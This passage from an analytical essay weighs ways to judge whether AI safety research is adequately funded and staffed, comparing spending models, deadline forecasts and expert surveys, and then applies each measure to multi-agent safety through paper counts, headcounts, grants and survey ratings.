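However, the baseline answer of spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person for a benefit worth only about $33,000. That benefit is the model's reduction in risk from 1% to 0.67%, valued at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The spending lasts ten years, but the model compares the value of a life with a single year's consumption.

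Dividing the value of a life by ten corrects the mismatch, and the best level of spending in the baseline is then zero. Jones's percentages now apply to risks ten times as large, so the best level would be 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The survey did not ask about the next ten years alone, but anyone who accepts estimates that high for the coming decade could still use the model to argue for spending at these levels.

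The model's most important and least certain input is how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, but nobody has measured the effect. The model also treats all ways of reducing risk as one activity, so it can't be used to compare research with regulation, or scalable oversight with adversarial robustness.

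It also doesn't account for how fast a field can grow. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. According to a column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, actual spending was 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. At $1 million per researcher, including compute, $290 billion would pay for 290,000 people, but the 2025 headcount included only about 600 at technical safety organisations.

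According to Carter and Gevorkian, Congress's sharp increase in Alzheimer's funding in 2016 overburdened NIH staff, and some researchers added references to the disease to barely related grant proposals. A more modest standard would therefore be as much money as good researchers can use well. That amount grows as the field trains more people, so a funder could meet the standard every year and still spend far less than Jones's figure.

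### Finishing in time

When a problem becomes dangerous only once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, research effort is enough if researchers solve the problem before then. This standard comes closest to what people care about, but applying it requires forecasting how much work remains and when AI systems will reach that level.

Suppose a problem needs another 2,000 researcher-years. A hundred people work on it now, and their number grows by 20% a year, close to the estimates for the whole field. They would finish in about 8.4 years. If developers needed the solution in four years, the researchers would have done 29% of the work by then. To finish on time, the field would have to start with about 340 people.

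Adding researchers doesn't always speed up the work. In the hypothetical case of safety training that wears off over months, a test that follows a system for a year takes a year however many people run it. If the researchers need three such tests, each designed from the results of the last, they need at least three years. Starting early matters more for such a problem than having a large budget later.

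The deadline is very uncertain. In February 2026, organisers of a gathering for leaders in existential risk work asked 59 of them when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave even odds of this by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. A project that began at the end of 2026 and took 8.4 years would finish in 2035, about two years too late if AI reached this point in 2033 but in time if it did so in 2036.

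The case for research can also be weaker if powerful AI may be only a few years away. Dickens argues that research is most beneficial over long periods, so funders should then put more into getting governments to adopt safety measures. That argument applies better to new theories than to work that developers can use within months, such as monitoring AI agents.

Governments and companies can also postpone the deadline by slowing AI development. Gan compares the two approaches in a model of one AI company that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Without intervention, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.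 If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Safety research does more good early in the 18 months, because what researchers learn reduces every later risk.

The starting probabilities are assumptions based on judgements about a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results are only as reliable as those judgements. The results still show how much the answer can depend on the standard used. A fall in risk from 25% to 14% could easily be worth two months of customer services, so an economist might recommend that much safety research and perhaps more. But someone who wanted the risk below 1% before the company went ahead would call the same research inadequate.

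### Asking experts

Experts can combine what they know about a problem's importance, its difficulty and the current effort without writing any of it down as a formula. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, mainly authors of important papers in each area, and 53 took part. Each respondent chose the fields they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

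- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages to score how promising each area was. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings.

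| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
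| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Most of the top-ranked areas had only three or four raters each. If one of the three people who rated the importance of predicting new abilities had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped from first to sixth. The scores in the last two rows of the table are less than one point apart, but one score comes from four people and the other from sixteen. Respondents favoured practical testing and monitoring over theory, and this broader pattern is more reliable because many separate ratings support it. They also gave high scores to work on interactions among AI systems.

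O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to choose areas they knew, so many were probably rating their own specialities. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much self-interest affected the scores. Self-interest would help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

The ranking also depends somewhat on the scoring method. Numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would be equally reasonable, but it would move evaluation methods slightly ahead of research on how language models reason. Small differences in the scores therefore mean very little.

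O'Brien and colleagues also identified eight areas that respondents considered important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Most involve securing AI systems and the computers they run on. Controlling access to models, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Others involve understanding models in depth, including ways to get a model to report what it knows. Such areas may need larger, longer programmes. An area with a threshold of $30 million would deserve a low tractability score in this survey even if that sum would solve the problem, so a funder with $100 million shouldn't treat the main ranking as a list of priorities.

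The survey did not measure how much effort each area already received. Respondents may have taken this into account, since the question was about an additional $10 million, but the survey did not record what they believed about current spending. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relative to their importance. Of the 31 respondents who favoured testing and similar work, five wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle.

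Other measures of current effort conflict. Benchmarks for AI agents received about half of Open Philanthropy's money for technical research projects in 2024, yet very few conference papers deal with dangerous-capability evaluations. The money may not have produced papers yet, or the results may have appeared outside conferences. Without a figure for current effort, a high score shows only that a few experts expected more money to help.

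Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside did rate current effort in a 2022 series of posts on what they called pragmatic AI safety. They gave each research area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and explained each rating. Four of their areas show how much neglectedness can matter:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Who was working on it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
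| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | A new area with early results |
| Systems that avoid seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 | A handful of people |
| AI that does moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Nobody |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Numerous researchers |

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied only importance and tractability. Doing the same with Hendrycks and Woodside's dot ratings gives adversarial robustness 6 and moral philosophy 3. Including neglectedness leaves robustness at 6 but raises moral philosophy to 9. Hendrycks and Woodside didn't multiply the dots, which are too coarse for precise ranking, but the example shows that leaving out current effort can reverse which problem ranks higher.

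Hendrycks and Woodside's neglectedness ratings were personal judgements, but later counts broadly support them. For example, Delaney and colleagues counted far fewer company papers on either honest AI or power-seeking than on robustness. Hendrycks and Woodside also pointed to gaps within the crowded field of robustness research. Few academics studied robustness in very large systems, for instance, because they lacked the computing power.

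The 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026 rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). This is closer to the question a funder faces. Efforts to stop people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, while efforts to stop misaligned AI from taking over averaged −0.14. When the leaders chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

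These respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, so they did not think the danger was small. A respondent can consider misaligned AI the greatest threat and still think that an additional dollar would do more good elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues could not have found this preference, because their survey covered only technical research.

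The average also hides a split by how soon respondents expected advanced AI. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more into preventing a misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Critics of the survey pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people from one part of the safety community, and that some respondents had read memos urging more work on human power grabs before they answered. The wording was also ambiguous. Some probably thought they were dividing a fixed budget, while others may have wanted every budget to grow. A clearer survey would tell each expert the current spending on every problem and ask them to divide an imaginary $100 million among the problems.

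## Multi-agent safety put through each measure

Multi-agent safety is a good test case because most of the studies that count papers or people, or survey experts, give it its own category, and some of its funding is public.

### What a solution would have to cover

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues describe the risks in detail and call them "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They attribute this partly to how few advanced multi-agent systems were in use in early 2025, and partly to how many problems remain unsolved for single systems. The paper's 44 contributors came from universities, non-profits and AI companies. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, published it.

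One of their experiments shows why making each system safe may not be enough. They trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, which they describe as the Indian convention. Each rule was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

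Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

| Failure | The agents' situation | Example | Likely effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | They share a goal but choose actions that clash | Two cars block an ambulance | The problem should shrink as agents communicate better |
| Conflict | Their goals partly differ, and all end up worse off than necessary | Agents use up a shared resource | The problem may get worse |
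| Collusion | They cooperate when people want them to compete | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive | The problem may get worse |

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" lists seven conditions that can cause failures among AI agents, such as feedback loops, errors that spread through a network, and harmless systems that become dangerous in combination. A solution would need tests that predict how groups of agents behave in real use, and ways to keep a group stable when some of its members are hostile. Research on conflict and collusion among capable systems addresses the hardest part of the problem, because better AI alone is unlikely to fix those failures.

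### Papers

Delaney and colleagues found no multi-agent safety papers among the 80 company papers they collected from January 2022 to July 2024. They note in a footnote that Google DeepMind had published on multi-agent interactions in general, and give as an example a paper by Agapiou and colleagues about Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations for testing how well AI agents get along with unfamiliar partners.

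Others treat the same work as relevant to safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid $134,175 for a Melting Pot contest in 2023, which drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Research on multi-agent evaluations ranked seventh in O'Brien and colleagues' expert survey, and they cite Agapiou's paper as an example. The zero therefore means that Delaney's team judged nothing the companies published to be specifically about multi-agent safety, not that none of it was useful for multi-agent safety.

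The zero is also out of date, because DeepMind has since published "Distributional AGI Safety", on the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of less capable systems working together. Seven contributors to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also listed DeepMind as an affiliation, but Delaney's team might not have credited that report to the company because its first author works elsewhere.

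The conference tracker lists 45 of its 2,328 safety papers (1.9%) under multi-agent safety, while Silva and Oduro put 19 of 2,182 (0.9%) there. Much of the difference in counts may arise because the tracker also covers 2026, which accounts for 999 of its safety papers. If multi-agent papers made up the same share every year, only about 25 of the 45 would date from 2020 to 2025, the years Silva and Oduro studied.

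Two people could check the tracker's 45 papers in a few days. For each paper, they could ask whether it studies several AI systems that affect one another, whether those systems are advanced models or simple programs in a toy game, and whether the failure would persist if the systems became more capable.

GT-HarmBench, a 2026 benchmark from the EuroSafeAI Lab at the University of Toronto, would probably pass all three tests. The lab gave 15 leading language models 2,009 high-stakes scenarios based on classic game theory dilemmas. The models reached the best collective outcome in 62% of cases. They cooperated in only 44% of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. These results are direct evidence about conflict, but short dilemmas are little guide to how thousands of agents would behave over several months.

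### People

The 2025 headcount lists two groups under multi-agent alignment. Vincent Conitzer's group has eight full-time equivalents and the company Softmax has three. Together they make up 11 of the 645 people on the technical list, or 1.7%. Leaving out organisations that had closed raises the share to 1.8%.

The list omits the EuroSafeAI Lab and Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford, which studies how AI agents learn in one another's presence. It also omits researchers at Michigan, Washington and Bonn who have grants for multi-agent work. Any multi-agent researchers at DeepMind are included in the list's miscellaneous category, so they can't be counted separately.

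A yearly review of research agendas gives a higher estimate, with 10 people working on theory for aligning multiple AIs and 10 to 15 on tools for it. Several researchers appear under both agendas, so the total may be below 20. The review groups these two agendas with four others, on topics such as aligning AI with many people's values. All six together have an estimated 40 to 65 people, though some may be counted twice.

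Some new researchers are also easy to miss. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes two whom the Cooperative AI Foundation supported through the MATS training programme. One studied how accurately language models predict what information other models have, which fits multi-agent safety well. The other measured how much power AI agents gain in various tests, a risk that a single agent can also pose.

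### Money

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants up to December 2024, worth about $2.7 million plus smaller sums in pounds and euros. A later list adds five more. At rough exchange rates ($1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 cents to the Swedish krona), the 17 grants come to about $3.7 million. Their descriptions suggest the following division:

| Main subject | Grants | Approximate amount |
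|---|---|---|
| How AI agents cooperate, compete or learn from one another | 11 | $2.2 million |
| How people judge agents' behaviour, or how AI negotiates with people | 2 | $950,000 |
| AI that serves groups of people | 2 | $450,000 |
| Coercion and international security | 2 | $100,000 |

About 60% of the money therefore went to work directly on interacting AI agents. None of the 17 descriptions mentions collusion, although some of the researchers may study it. This may be because the foundation, as its name suggests, mostly funds work to help agents cooperate, whereas collusion is cooperation that people don't want.

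Spreading each grant evenly over its stated years gives about $1.3 million for 2024 and $1.2 million for 2025. The true 2025 figure is higher, because the foundation had made four more grants that it hadn't yet listed. The 2024 figure is about 2.5% of what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research projects that year. The 2025 figure is only 0.2% of the roughly $566 million that 13 AI safety funders gave that year, but that total also covers policy work, training and other work.

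Grants also pay for only part of the work. Conitzer's lab received $500,000 over about five years, or about $100,000 a year. That could not support eight full-time researchers, so the lab must have other income.

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, could be giving a larger sum. According to Manifund, cooperation between advanced AI systems is one of Macroscopic's three priorities within AI safety. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025, but Manifund has no breakdown by problem. If the three priorities received equal shares, cooperation would get $10 million, about eight times the Cooperative AI Foundation's figure for the year. The equal split is only a guess, and if Macroscopic also funds the foundation, adding the two amounts would count some money twice.

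Funding should increase after 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call for proposals worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British agency ARIA as partners. If the funders spend the full $10 million over two years, they will add $5 million a year, about four times the foundation's listed grants for 2025.

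The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, covers the kind of work that the earlier grants often missed. It funds research on large networks of agents that belong to different people or companies, and lists collusion as one of the dangers. Projects can receive up to $1 million each. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, and companies may join a project but not lead it.

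These conditions fit Delaney and colleagues' prediction that multi-agent safety might progress slowly without outside money. DeepMind's part in the call complicates this, since a company is helping to provide that money. The funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026. The number of strong proposals they had to reject would be a good sign of whether the field still lacks money.

### Expert judgement

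The expert survey had six items on multi-agent interactions. All of them ranked in the top 18 of the 76 areas with enough ratings.

| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected abilities in groups | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
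| 16 | Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 17 | Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| 18 | Network effects and instability | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years. The high ranks are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the six results probably come from mostly the same seven people. If one of them had given the top area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, that area would have dropped from 7th to 14th.

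The report also gives the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.00 in the tables and 4.14 in the text. The higher figure would move the area from eighth place to sixth, but it is probably a mistake, because six whole-number ratings can't average 4.14.

Respondents may have favoured their own specialities, but that applies to every category, and only one other category, on evaluations for specific dangers such as cyberattacks, had all its areas in the top 30.

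### Comparing the results

| Measure | Result | What a funder might conclude | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | A detailed report by 44 contributors calls the risks understudied | The problem deserves attention | The publisher funds this kind of research |
| Company papers, 2022 to July 2024 | 0 of 80 | Companies leave the problem to others | DeepMind did related work and has since published on the topic |
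| Conference papers | 45 of 2,328 (1.9%) | Few safety researchers work on it | Abstracts may hide relevant work or exaggerate its relevance |
| Headcount | 11 of 645 (1.7%) | The field needs more people | Several university groups are missing |
| Listed foundation grants | About $1.2 million in 2025 | A modest grant would make a large difference | Macroscopic's spending is unknown, and up to $10 million more is on the way |
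| Expert ratings | Six areas in the top 18 | More money would bring progress | Each area had only four to seven raters on at least one question |

Most of the measures suggest that the problem is important and has few people working on it, but they are not independent, because in a small field a few people can influence several measures at once. Conitzer contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, leads the larger of the two groups in the headcount, and received one of the foundation's largest grants. He is also the first author of a paper that the expert survey cites as an example, and O'Brien's team set out to invite such authors. Contributors to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* led or co-led six of the foundation's 17 grants.

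Their prominence doesn't make them wrong, and specialists are often the first to notice a new danger. But the paper counts deserve more weight than the agreement between the report and the expert ratings, because the people who made the counts had no obvious stake in this problem.

### Changing the definition

A narrower definition would include only research on advanced systems that act for different owners. If half of the tracker's 45 papers met it, their share of safety papers would fall to about 1%. Counting only the foundation's 11 grants on interacting AI agents would cut the yearly total to about $700,000 for 2024 and $500,000 for 2025. Many of those projects study simple agents in games, so a strict reader would cut the total further.

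A broader definition could include safety methods that use several AI systems, such as debate, which could fail if the debaters colluded. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for safer AI involve several agents. Adding all of the tracker's papers on scalable oversight and control would raise the count from 45 to 218, or 9.4% of safety papers. That count would be too high, because many papers on oversight have nothing to do with interactions between AI systems.

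Counting general research on multi-agent learning would raise the share more. The tracker classed 53,466 conference papers as something other than safety. If 209 of them (0.4%) studied how AI agents coordinate or compete, adding them would bring the share to 10%. Probably at least that many did, because researchers have studied coordination among artificial agents for decades. With these papers included, the problem no longer looks especially neglected.

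However, Hammond and colleagues note that much of this research assumes that all the agents have the same goal. It therefore mostly concerns miscoordination, the failure that better AI is most likely to fix. The broadest definition adds many papers, but it probably adds much less work on conflict and collusion among advanced systems.

The evidence indicates that until the end of 2025, few people worked specifically on conflict and collusion among advanced AI systems, and the traceable funding was small. This finding is fairly firm because the papers, the people and the listed grants all support it, and including general research on coordination would change it little. Unpublished company work and Macroscopic's grants are the main things that could overturn this conclusion.

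It is less certain that the effort was too small. If effort should be proportional to harm, a share of about 2% is too low only when these failures account for more than about 2% of the expected harm from AI. Hammond and colleagues don't estimate that figure, but anyone who expects millions of agents to trade, negotiate and run infrastructure for different owners would probably put it well above 2%. On the broadest definition, these failures would have to account for more than about 10% of the expected harm, which is much more debatable.

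The least certain part is whether the problem needs even more money after the 2026 call. A funder deciding now could start by reading the 45 papers and asking the call's organisers which good proposals they turned down. If few of those papers and few of those proposals deal with collusion, it would make sense to look for researchers who could start that work.
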